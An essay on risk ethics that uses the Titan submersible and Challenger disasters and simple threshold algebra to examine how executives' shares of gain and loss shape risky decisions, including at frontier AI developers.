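# Who decides and who is exposed: engineers, executives and operators in hazardous technologies and frontier AI

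## Three roles in a dangerous decision: who decides, who is exposed, who gains

Every hazardous technology involves people who can approve a dangerous step, people who would suffer in an accident, and people who gain if the step goes well. Sometimes one person fills all three roles, as when a mountaineer picks a route and climbs it. In large organisations, the roles usually fall to different people. A manager who clears a rocket for launch stays on the ground, and a power company's executives approve a reactor's operating plan far from the towns downwind of it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same issue on a larger scale, because a few people there can approve the release of a system that might harm people who have never dealt with the company.

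Many people suspect that separating those who decide from those who are exposed helps cause disasters, since it is easier to risk someone else's life than one's own. If so, an obvious remedy is to make the people who decide share the danger. But the suspicion may be wrong, or right only for some kinds of danger, and testing it requires clear names for the parties.

### The three-party model

The philosophers Hermansson and Hansson named these roles in 2007. In their three-party model, the *decision-maker* is the person or body that can approve or stop a hazardous step. The "risk-exposed", or *risk-bearers*, are the people who would be harmed if the hazard occurred. A *beneficiary* is anyone who gains if the step goes ahead and turns out well. One person may hold two or all three of these roles.

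Hermansson and Hansson put seven questions to any risky plan. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, go through all seven for a new type of nuclear plant. In plain words they are:

1. How much do the risk-bearers themselves gain from the danger?
2. Is the split of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could compensation, or a different split, make it less unfair?
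4. How far do the risk-bearers decide about the danger themselves?
5. Can the risk-bearers get all the information that matters about it?
6. Are there risk-bearers whom nobody can inform or consult?
7. Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure?

The answers to most of these questions are matters of degree. A town that votes for a power station partly chooses its own exposure, though less fully than a mountaineer does. Compensation is awkward because paying people to accept a danger can look like bribery. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand discuss social benefits as an alternative. The sixth question covers people not yet born, who will live with nuclear waste but cannot take part in decisions about it.

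The three roles need to be listed separately because the standard way to weigh a risk leaves them out. Expected-utility reasoning multiplies the value *u* of each possible outcome by its probability *p* and adds up the results, so an option is worth Σ*pu*. Suppose a step brings Anna a certain gain of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 50. The sum is 10 − 5 = 5, and the step looks worth taking. The sum is still 5 if the loss would fall on Ben, who gains nothing, but for Ben alone the step is worth −5. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* criticises utilitarian theory for drawing no moral line between running a serious danger for one's own advantage and imposing the same danger on someone else.

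Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, gives a reason why it is not enough to give Ben's loss a larger weight in the sum. People reasonably differ in how much they fear the worst outcome compared with the average one. An outsider choosing for them has to guess at those attitudes, which vary from one area of life to another and may change as a result of the decision itself. Jonker concludes that the people affected by a risky decision should take part in making it. Where that is impractical, the decision should lean towards caution about losses to the most vulnerable, partly because decision-makers have incentives to take more risk than the people affected would. Jonker is writing about factories, dams and aid projects in poor countries, where decision-makers can often find the people affected and talk to them. When millions of people bear the risk, they can hardly take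 part except by voting or relying on a regulator.

### The person who knows the hazard best

The fifth of the seven questions is about whether the risk-bearers know enough, but none is about whether the decision-maker does. This is a serious omission in technical enterprises, where the person who best understands the danger is often an engineer some way below the person who makes the decision. For instance, the engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 did not have the final say and were not on board.

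*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) gives experts only a "subsidiary" role, alongside journalists. This seems to understate their importance in hazardous technology. A decision-maker who has not studied the hull or the reactor learns of the danger mainly from someone who has, and may never learn of it if that person keeps quiet or leaves.

Experts are also distinct from *operators*, the people who run the hazardous system day to day, such as astronauts, control-room workers, and engineers running an AI model. An operator may notice a fault before anyone else. Astronauts and control-room workers are usually close enough for the fault to kill them, whereas a design engineer can understand a machine thoroughly without ever going near it.

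### Kinds of exposure

*Exposure* is what a person would lose in a failure, and the term is vague unless the kind is specified. Bodily exposure is the risk of death, injury or illness. Financial exposure is the risk of losing savings, investments or wages. Legal exposure is the risk of a prosecution, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence, and reputational exposure is the risk of losing the good opinion of colleagues, customers or the public.

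Someone can have a large part in one of these roles and none in another. A shareholder in a chemical works can lose only the price of the shares, because the law limits owners' liability. A night-shift worker at the same plant may own no shares and can die there. An inspector who signs a false certificate risks prison over an explosion hundreds of miles away.

Different kinds of exposure can give people reasons to make opposite decisions. Someone who might die in a failure has a reason to stop, but if that person's savings are also tied up in the project, they may have a reason to carry on when stopping would ruin it.

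### The *Titan* submersible

On 18 June 2023 the submersible *Titan* imploded about 3,350 metres down, on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*. All five people aboard died instantly. The pressure hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, and no government or certifying body had approved it. The pilot was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the company that built the vessel.

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Rush was co-founder, chief executive, secretary of the board, chief pilot and primary investor, and several employees also regarded him as the safety officer. The board of directors had formal authority over him, but he controlled what information reached it, and a retired rear admiral who sat on the board could not recall a director ever openly disagreeing at a meeting.

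Rush also stood to gain from every dive that went ahead. Passengers paid $250,000 each in 2022 and 2023, and the money went into running the company, which was close to failing. Rush himself advanced it $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023. He therefore had a financial reason to dive despite the risk to his own life, and an incident in July 2021 suggests that the financial reason could prevail. Equipment for dropping ballast failed during a dive to the wreck, and the mission director repeatedly ordered the release of the whole weight tray so that the vessel could rise. Rush overruled the order because the company had no spare tray and later expeditions depended on it. He proposed instead to return to the seabed and wait up to 24 hours for corrosion to free the emergency weights. He relented only after *Titan* had shed weight without losing the tray. The U.S. Coast Guard judged that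 the harm to the company's finances and reputation influenced his reluctance.

The four others on the last dive, according to GeekWire, were the *Titanic* expert P.H. Nargeolet, the businessmen Hamish Harding and Shahzada Dawood, and Dawood's 19-year-old son Suleman. They faced the same physical danger as Rush but had far less say in the decisions. OceanGate's paying passengers also knew less than he did. The Coast Guard found that Rush had falsely claimed large safety margins, misled passengers about testing and exaggerated the number of test dives. When OceanGate cancelled its 2019 expedition, it blamed a problem with the support ship in its letter to customers and did not mention a large crack in the hull *Titan* had at the time. Passengers had some warning, because the 2023 liability waiver described the vessel as experimental three times. But OceanGate went through the terms and collected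 signatures only after people had paid and travelled to the port, when backing out was hardest.

In 2019 OceanGate's director of engineering saw worrying sensor data and refused to approve the earlier hull, which blocked that season's *Titanic* expedition. By his account, he lost his job over it. In 2022 a contractor raised several safety concerns, including a loud bang that passengers had heard inside the replacement hull. An OceanGate director replied, "You have a bad attitude, you don't have an explorer mindset," and the company sent her home early. By the 2023 season the post of director of engineering was empty, so nobody in that job could block the expedition.

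By then, nobody at OceanGate properly understood the vessel it was operating. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded in *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169* (2026) that OceanGate did not know how long the hull would stay safe over repeated dives, and that the company's structure and power dynamics hindered its management of risk. Rush relied on acoustic sensors to warn him in time to surface, but nobody had tested whether they would do so reliably.

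*Titan* is evidence against the idea that sharing the danger makes people careful, since Rush shared it completely. The most likely explanation is overconfidence, which the Coast Guard gives as part of the reason he kept diving. Someone who thinks a hull is sound has little reason to fear dying in it. However, this is only one case, and nobody can now ask Rush what he believed.

The American seaman's manslaughter statute allows courts to imprison ships' masters and company executives whose negligence kills. The Coast Guard would have recommended referring Rush to the Department of Justice had he survived. It sought no civil penalties against OceanGate because the company had permanently stopped operating at sea.

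### Which combinations of roles are a problem

Hansson's 2018 ethical risk analysis turns the three roles into a procedure. The analyst first identifies the people concerned and sorts them into risk-bearers, beneficiaries and decision-makers, then classifies them more finely, looking for ethically problematic combinations of roles. Finally, the analyst examines those people's situation more closely, including whether each person's benefits outweigh that person's risks (the test that Ben's case fails), how risks and benefits fall across the group, what rights people have, and who holds power over whom. Hansson intends this to supplement the usual study of probabilities and damage, which leaves such matters out.

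The seven questions point to some of the troublesome combinations. In one, the decision-maker gains from a danger that other people bear. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand see this mainly as a matter of trust, because the public may stop believing such a person and may then refuse to cooperate with later policies. Jonker's remark about incentives suggests that the decision itself may be worse, which is a more direct harm. In another combination, someone like Ben bears the risk but neither gains nor has a say.

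Who should bear responsibility is less clear. The International Atomic Energy Agency places the prime responsibility for nuclear safety on whoever is responsible for the facility. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand would place it on those who both benefit from the activity and decide to start it. Their wording makes it harder for a beneficiary with real influence to shift responsibility onto the plant's licence-holder. But it could leave no one with prime responsibility if one body decides and a different one benefits.

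Rush made the decisions, stood to gain from them and was exposed to the risk himself. His power over others explains more here than his combination of roles. As early as 2015, on a test dive with an older submersible, an employee warned that a hatch was not properly secured, and the mission director let Rush dive anyway. OceanGate's near-miss report attributed this to Rush's authority and the presence of important guests. His being aboard did not make it easier for the employee to stop him, and may have made it harder.

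### Frontier AI developers and catastrophe

A *frontier AI developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It can approve other hazardous steps besides releasing a model to the public. Its staff may use the model inside the company before a release, or without one, and this *internal deployment* has its own dangers if the model can act on the company's computers.

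In discussions of AI, *catastrophe* can mean anything from human extinction to a disaster that most of humanity would survive, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals or an epidemic caused by a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help.

The size of the event determines what a decision-maker has to lose. If an AI model were used in a cyberattack on hospitals, the executive who approved it would probably be unhurt, but would face lawsuits, a fall in the company's value and public anger. Extinction would kill the executive along with everyone else and leave no courts or share prices, so the threat of legal or financial loss can add nothing to the fear of death. The executive and a farmer who has never used a computer would be in equal physical danger, but they would differ in what they stood to gain from the risk and in whether anyone had asked them about taking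 it.

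## Theory: how a decision-maker's own share of the loss and the gain changes the choice

If an executive stands to gain more from an AI model than a farmer does, the executive has a reason to accept a higher chance of catastrophe, even one that would kill them both. We can calculate how much higher with simple algebra.

### The risk threshold

Suppose a decision-maker can either go ahead with a hazardous step or leave things as they are. Let *p* be the probability that the step causes a catastrophe, *B* the total gain to everyone if it doesn't, and *L* the total loss to everyone if it does. The decision-maker gets a share β (beta) of the gain and bears a share λ (lambda) of the loss. Assume for now that they are self-interested and risk-neutral, so a certain loss of 10 seems as bad to them as a one-in-ten chance of losing 100.

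Going ahead gives the decision-maker an expected gain of (1 − *p*)β*B* and an expected loss of *p*λ*L*. They go ahead as long as the gain is larger:

(1 − *p*)β*B* > *p*λ*L*

Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives β*B* > *p*(β*B* + λ*L*). The decision-maker therefore goes ahead whenever *p* is below

*p\** = β*B* / (β*B* + λ*L*)

This is the *risk threshold*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker would still go ahead. For society as a whole, both shares are 1, so the threshold is *B*/(*B* + *L*).

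Suppose a step would bring society a gain of 1 if it succeeded and a loss of 99 if it failed. Society gains on average only if the chance of failure is below 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. For an executive who would get a tenth of the gain and bear a thousandth of the loss, that threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.099), or about 50%. At a 40% chance of failure, the expected value of going ahead is −39 for society and about +0.02 for the executive, who would approve it.

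It is tempting to blame this on how little the executive has to lose. But someone who bore only a millionth of the loss, and got only a millionth of the gain, would have a threshold of 1%, exactly the same as society's. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by β*B* makes the reason clear:

*p\** = 1 / (1 + (λ/β)(*L*/*B*))

The two shares matter only through their ratio. Here are some thresholds for the same step:

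| Decision-maker | Share of gain (β) | Share of loss (λ) | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| The executive | 0.1 | 0.001 | 50% |
| The same executive with a tenth of the loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| An ordinary citizen | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1% |
| A safety inspector | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Someone with nothing to lose | 0.1 | 0 | 100% |

An inspector who gets little credit for a safe approval but could go to prison for a bad one can be too cautious from society's point of view. Making people more exposed is therefore not always an improvement, and knowing that someone is exposed is not enough to predict how careful they will be.

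The formula also assumes that the decision-maker loses nothing by stopping, which is often untrue. If stopping would mean a loss of *C*, the threshold rises to (β*B* + *C*)/(β*B* + λ*L*). With a *C* of 0.05, the executive's threshold rises from 50% to 75%. Stockton Rush faced a loss of this kind, because OceanGate was short of money and needed its expeditions to go ahead.

Frontier AI developers have published little that would let an outsider fill in these numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no developer that stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity.

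### When the loss is everyone's life

If *L* is the death of all eight billion people alive, each person, including the head of an AI company, bears one eight-billionth of it. A share that small doesn't by itself make anyone reckless, because if the gains were spread as evenly, everyone's β would also be one eight-billionth and each person's threshold would match society's.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) gets the same result from a model of economic growth. In the model, society can run an advanced AI, and each year of use makes everyone 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Population size multiplies both the lives at risk and the extra growth, so it cancels out and does not affect the best time to switch the AI off.

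An executive whose share of the gain is larger than their share of the loss has a higher threshold than society does. Suppose an executive's share of the gain is a thousand times the average person's, while their share of the loss is the same as everyone else's. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, the executive's threshold is 91%, compared with 1% for society. Large pay packages, company stock and the prospect of fame could all have this effect.

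However, that calculation assumes that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Jones finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. If the value of extra money falls faster, so that even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount of well-being, it is best to run the AI for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not run it at all in either case. Jones says the annual risks are made up, so these figures are useful for comparison but not as forecasts.

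In the faster-falling version, people who are already rich should accept much less risk in exchange for more money. Its scale puts being dead at 0 and average American consumption at 6, and no amount of money can take anyone above 7. An average American offered unlimited wealth should accept up to a one-in-seven chance of death, since (1 − *p*) × 7, where *p* is the chance of death, exceeds 6 up to that point. Someone who consumes ten times the average is at 6.9 and should accept only about a 1.4% chance. If this version is roughly right, more money is a poor reason for a wealthy executive to gamble with extinction. Fame and extra years of life may not lose their appeal in the same way.

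*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers how AI far more capable than humans could change the life expectancy of people alive today, judged from their own point of view. In the simplest model, they have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

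The 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy, not a recommendation to accept such a risk. Bostrom later lets safety improve over time and accounts for people's dislike of gambling with their lives, which often makes it better to delay, usually modestly. But even the simple model shows that people who would all die in a catastrophe can have very different break-even points. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left would break even at 67% and a person with 60 years left at 25%. Bostrom makes the same point about the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose by an early launch. Those who take part in a successful launch might also gain extra profit and glory, a difference that the paper mentions only briefly but that matters more for the split between decision-makers and everyone else.

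Bostrom's calculation also leaves out people not yet born. If their lives count, *L* may be vastly larger than the eight billion deaths, and society's threshold could be far below that of any living person, even one with no special stake in AI. Other assumptions raise society's threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that for a planner who acts for everyone but gives less weight to the distant future, fast growth now might outweigh even certain extinction later. So people who agree on what an executive has to gain can still disagree about how far the executive's threshold is from society's.

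### When the damage is more than the company can pay

Courts would still function after a smaller catastrophe, and they can increase a decision-maker's share of the loss by ordering them to pay for it. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a λ of 1, and its threshold could not be higher than society's, but no company or person can pay more than they have.

Raising a penalty beyond what a person owns does not add to its deterrent effect. This is the *judgment-proof problem*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that a person with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

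Suppose the utility expects to make $10 million from a step that might cause $2 billion of damage. If it could pay in full, its threshold would be 10/(10 + 2,000), or 0.5%. Because it can lose only its $100 million, the threshold is 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%. If the possible damage were $20 billion, the socially desirable threshold would be about ten times lower, but the utility's would still be about 9%.

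The company's shareholders and managers may have even less at stake. Under *limited liability*, a shareholder with $5,000 in the utility can lose no more than that. A salaried manager might lose only a job. They all have a reason to take more risk because someone else would bear part of the loss, which is called *moral hazard*.

The legal rule for deciding who pays also affects how much care a company takes. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the utility, which can pay at most $100 million, faces a 2% chance of a $1 billion accident and could cut this to 1% by spending $1.5 million. The precaution is worth buying for society because it reduces the expected loss by $10 million. Under strict liability, however, it lowers the utility's own expected payment only from $2 million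 to $1 million, so a self-interested utility would not buy it. Under a negligence rule that counts the precaution as due care, the utility would buy it, because spending $1.5 million would remove the whole $2 million expected payment. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule can bring about the right level of care even when a company could not pay for the whole accident. Very poor companies will still take too little care, and a court has to know what proper care is, which may be hard for a new technology.

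People who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to buy liability insurance. If someone has $30,000 and faces a possible liability of $100,000, 70% of the premium for full coverage would go toward damages they would never have had to pay. A law could force them to insure, or bar anyone without enough assets from the activity. Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can improve decisions but may also keep out people of modest means whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance works best when the insurer can see how careful its customer is. An insurer can easily check that a plant has installed a safety device, but has much more trouble telling how well the plant trains its operators.

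*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies these ideas to frontier AI developers. It adds other reasons why a company might be careless, including competition for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government rescue. The paper recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks only, from a specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although the company did not fund the research. The plan still depends on an insurer being able to judge how careful an AI developer is without a long record of past accidents.

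### Liability in a race that could ruin everyone

The discussion so far has assumed that nothing happens if the decision-maker holds back, but in a race, a rival may go ahead instead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how much liability it would take to slow a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can.

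The model has two identical, risk-neutral competitors. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I* and, in the main version, takes the entire prize *V* if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both competitors lose an amount *D*. Waiting gives no protection from the other's failure, so *D* cancels out of the choice between leading and waiting. The threshold formula gives the same answer if λ*L* stands for the extra loss from going ahead, which is zero here.

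If *I* is 1, *D* is 100, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe, each competitor would deploy first once the prize was above 1.1. If they counted both competitors' losses, they should wait until the prize was above 23.3.

A private liability that only the first to deploy must pay does not cancel out. In the example, a liability of 50 on failure would raise the competitor's cut-off from 1.1 to 6.7, and one of 200 would raise it to 23.3. The general rule is to set the liability at 2*D*, the combined loss of two competitors who would each lose *D*.

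Nobody could collect this penalty after an extinction, so Tan proposes that the developer hand over collateral before deployment. The developer would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This does not quite fit the algebra, in which the developer pays only if the system fails. A penalty that is certain can be much smaller and have the same effect, so in the example it would need to be 20 instead of 200.

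Tan accepts that no company or country could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would help, particularly against disasters that people survive, though they might not help enough if a competitor believed that coming second meant losing everything. The result also depends heavily on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway and is just as likely to fail. If waiting created a real chance that nobody would deploy an unsafe system, fear of the shared disaster would again be a reason to wait, even without liability.

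### The case for making decision-makers share the danger

In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (tail events are rare, extreme outcomes), Taleb and Sandis (2013) defend a general rule that anyone whose actions might harm others should face some damage themselves. The damage can differ in kind from the harm, so a builder whose house collapses could pay money instead of being put to death.

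Their main argument is that a manager who collects a bonus in good years and pays nothing back in bad ones has a reason to prefer small, steady profits with a hidden chance of an enormous loss. This is right, but requiring only "some damage" is too weak. The executive with the 50% threshold already bears some damage, a thousandth of the total loss. To bring that threshold down to society's 1%, the executive would have to bear a tenth of the loss or give up most of their share of the gain.

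They also argue that a builder knows more about a house's foundations than the buyer or the inspector does, and can cut corners where nobody will look. Punishing the builder for a collapse gives the builder a reason to use that knowledge, even if nobody else has it. Exposure to the loss also gives people a reason to investigate risks. Suppose a safety test would raise the estimated chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 30%. Someone who would go ahead only if the chance were below 1% would change their decision, so they should be willing to pay for the test. The executive would go ahead even at 30%, so the test has no value to them.

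They also argue that exposure removes bad risk-takers. Dangerous drivers, for example, eventually crash and stop endangering others. This works for accidents that are common and fairly small. It offers little protection against a rare catastrophe, because a reckless decision-maker may have a long and successful career before one happens. It offers no protection against extinction, which would remove the careful people too.

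The last argument is that it seems unfair to take the rewards of a gamble and leave the losses to others, but sharing a danger does not make it fair to impose it. Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that people have a right not to be exposed to serious harm by others without sufficient reason. Rush's presence on *Titan* was not such a reason, and he had misled his passengers about the danger. Steigleder also holds that people have a limited right to do things that put others at risk, since otherwise hardly anyone could drive a car. On this view, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the reason for imposing it, and a decision-maker who is not exposed to the risk may still have a good reason.

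### Why sharing the danger may be unnecessary or fail

The threshold formula assumes a selfish decision-maker, but most people are not entirely selfish. Suppose the executive cares about everyone else's gains and losses a tenth as much as their own. Their effective share of the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.19, and their effective share of the loss rises from 0.001 to about 0.1. The threshold falls from 50% to about 1.9%. With a weight of only a hundredth, it would fall to 9%. When almost all of the loss falls on other people, a little concern for them can lower the threshold as much as a large personal stake in the loss.

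Concern for others is hard to check because an executive can easily claim to have it, whereas a board can see whether the executive has money in the company or is on the boat. Such concern also does not always favour caution. Bostrom points out that an old person may want to delay superintelligence for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may want to speed it up for a parent's.

Another problem is that people choose whether to expose themselves. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that workers learn about the dangers of a job by doing it and can quit if they dislike what they learn. Those who stay are likely to be the ones who mind the danger least or believe in it least. The same may be true of people who found risky companies or pilot experimental vessels. If ten engineers make honest but different estimates of how safe a submersible is, the one who volunteers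 to pilot it will probably be the most optimistic, so that person's willingness to go is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Exposure may also make people's judgement worse, because it is unpleasant to believe that one is in danger. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled this in the early 1980s. In their model, as summarised by FEE, a free-market education group, workers take a hazardous job for the higher pay, then persuade themselves that it is safe, and so do not buy the safety equipment on offer. Taleb and Sandis similarly concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies can end up taking more risk as a result.

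Evidence suggests that workers do not deceive themselves completely about danger. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites an earlier finding by Viscusi that workers in more dangerous industries saw their jobs as more dangerous, and that those who saw a risk were paid extra for it. But workers could rank jobs correctly and still underestimate the danger in all of them. An underestimate can cancel the effect of a decision-maker's own exposure. A personal stake might lower the highest chance of catastrophe an executive will accept from 50% to 1%, but an executive who estimates the chance at 0.1% will go ahead either way.

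## Space shuttle inquiries: engineers, managers and crew

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets had advised against launching in the cold, and managers who would stay on the ground had overruled them. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, later questioned most of the people involved, so the record of who thought what and whom they told is unusually full.

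### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's boosters in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. A leak through a joint could destroy the shuttle. On several earlier flights, gas had eaten into the first ring or slipped past it. The worst leak had come on the coldest launch, in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C). The Online Ethics Center has published a memo in which Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned before the accident that without urgent work on the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

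On 27 January the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Thiokol's engineers raised concerns that afternoon, and by 8.45 p.m. were presenting their charts by telephone to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Boisjoly worried that a cold ring hardens and seals more slowly, which he compared to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

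Marshall's managers did not like this. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he could not put numbers on his concern when asked. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the second ring would hold if the first did not. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

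The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the problem again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then agreed to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

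Lund explained why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, he said, but that night its people found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they could not.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the range the motor was qualified for. He later said he had also refused to sign the launch recommendation, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that one would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such papers. McDonald did oppose the launch, but he had not made this clear to everyone. Just before the private discussion, he had asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point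 about the second ring, and Hardy took this as support for launching.

The objection went no higher in the launch chain than Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager. His deputy suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided against it. Mulloy telephoned with Aldrich at about 11.30 that night about rough seas that might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the two-hour argument about the O-rings, which he considered settled. Four senior officials told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections: the head of space flight Jesse Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas, the director of the Kennedy Space Center, and Aldrich.

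| Group | What they knew | What they could stop | What they stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol engineers | The leak history and the effect of cold on the rings | Nothing directly; they could only advise | Standing with their managers if they pressed the point; reputation if a booster failed |
| Thiokol managers | The same data, and that their engineers objected | The launch, since Hardy would not overrule the contractor | A major customer's goodwill if they refused; money and reputation if a booster failed |
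| Marshall managers | Thiokol's first advice, but not how many of its engineers still disagreed | The launch, by holding it or by telling Aldrich | Schedule and reputation |
| NASA's senior launch officials | The ice and the weather, but not Thiokol's objection | The launch, at any time | Reputation |
| Crew | The cold and the ice, but not the danger to the rings | Their own part in it, by refusing to board | Their lives |

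Of the people in the table, only the crew were at risk of physical harm. The managers had a good deal of money and reputation to lose, and some of that pressure pushed them towards launching. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

### The engineers' and managers' estimates of failure

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle from people at NASA and its contractors. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100 per flight. Managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

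The engineers' figure had more evidence behind it. A NASA-linked safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design and that great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. These rates were for a single rocket, and each shuttle had two. NASA officials answered that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

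Some engineers were optimistic too. Marshall's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300 for the shuttle's main engines, while NASA's managers estimated 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, so people who make a machine may also overestimate its safety. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 67.5, according to Jackie Wattles in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* (2026). The working engineers had been roughly right, while the managers were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

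Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' optimism. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have believed their own figure because they talked so little with their engineers. Having to fly on the shuttle themselves would probably have changed their minds only in the first case, because managers who did not believe the official figure would then have had a reason to stop relying on it.

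### Did the crew consent?

One test in Hermansson and Hansson's three-party model is whether the people exposed to a risk have all the relevant information about it, and *Challenger*'s crew did not. The crew heard about the temperature and the ice on the launch pad, but the Rogers Commission found that nobody had told them of any concern about how the cold would affect the shuttle itself.

The crew had agreed to fly, and astronauts know that rockets sometimes explode. The best argument that this consent was enough is that nobody can brief a crew on every technical dispute. Mulloy testified that his office worked on many problems that never reached his superiors, and Hardy said that the teleconference was much like those before other flights. If managers told a crew about every doubt, the crew would have trouble picking out the serious ones.

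But this doubt was unusual, because the boosters' manufacturer had recommended against launching and changed its advice only after its customer objected. Donald Kutyna, an air force general on the commission, told Mulloy that after a two-hour argument with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Astronauts who accept the general danger of spaceflight have not agreed to a specific risk that managers have been warned about and they have not.

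Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, had even less chance than the professional astronauts to judge the risk. Feynman thought the worst effect of management's figures was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. He also guessed that McAuliffe was closer to understanding the true danger than NASA's managers implied. She may have been, but she cannot have known what the engineers had said the night before the launch.

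### Would the managers have launched if they had been aboard?

Commissioners can find out who joined a telephone call and who signed a fax, but they cannot test the natural assumption that Mason and Mulloy would have waited for warmer weather if they had been aboard the shuttle themselves.

The nearest thing to evidence is what officials said they would have done if they had known more. Thomas said he would not have launched, and William Lucas, Marshall's director, said he would have objected. They said this after seven deaths, to a commission that was deciding whom to blame. Even if they meant it, they were describing the effect of better information. Thomas would have learned about the O-rings from having a seat on the shuttle only if it had led him to ask more questions.

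Whether the managers who knew about the objection would have launched with themselves aboard depends on how large they thought the danger was. A manager who really believed the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000 probably would have, but one who privately put it at 1 in 200 might have launched only if they were staying on the ground.

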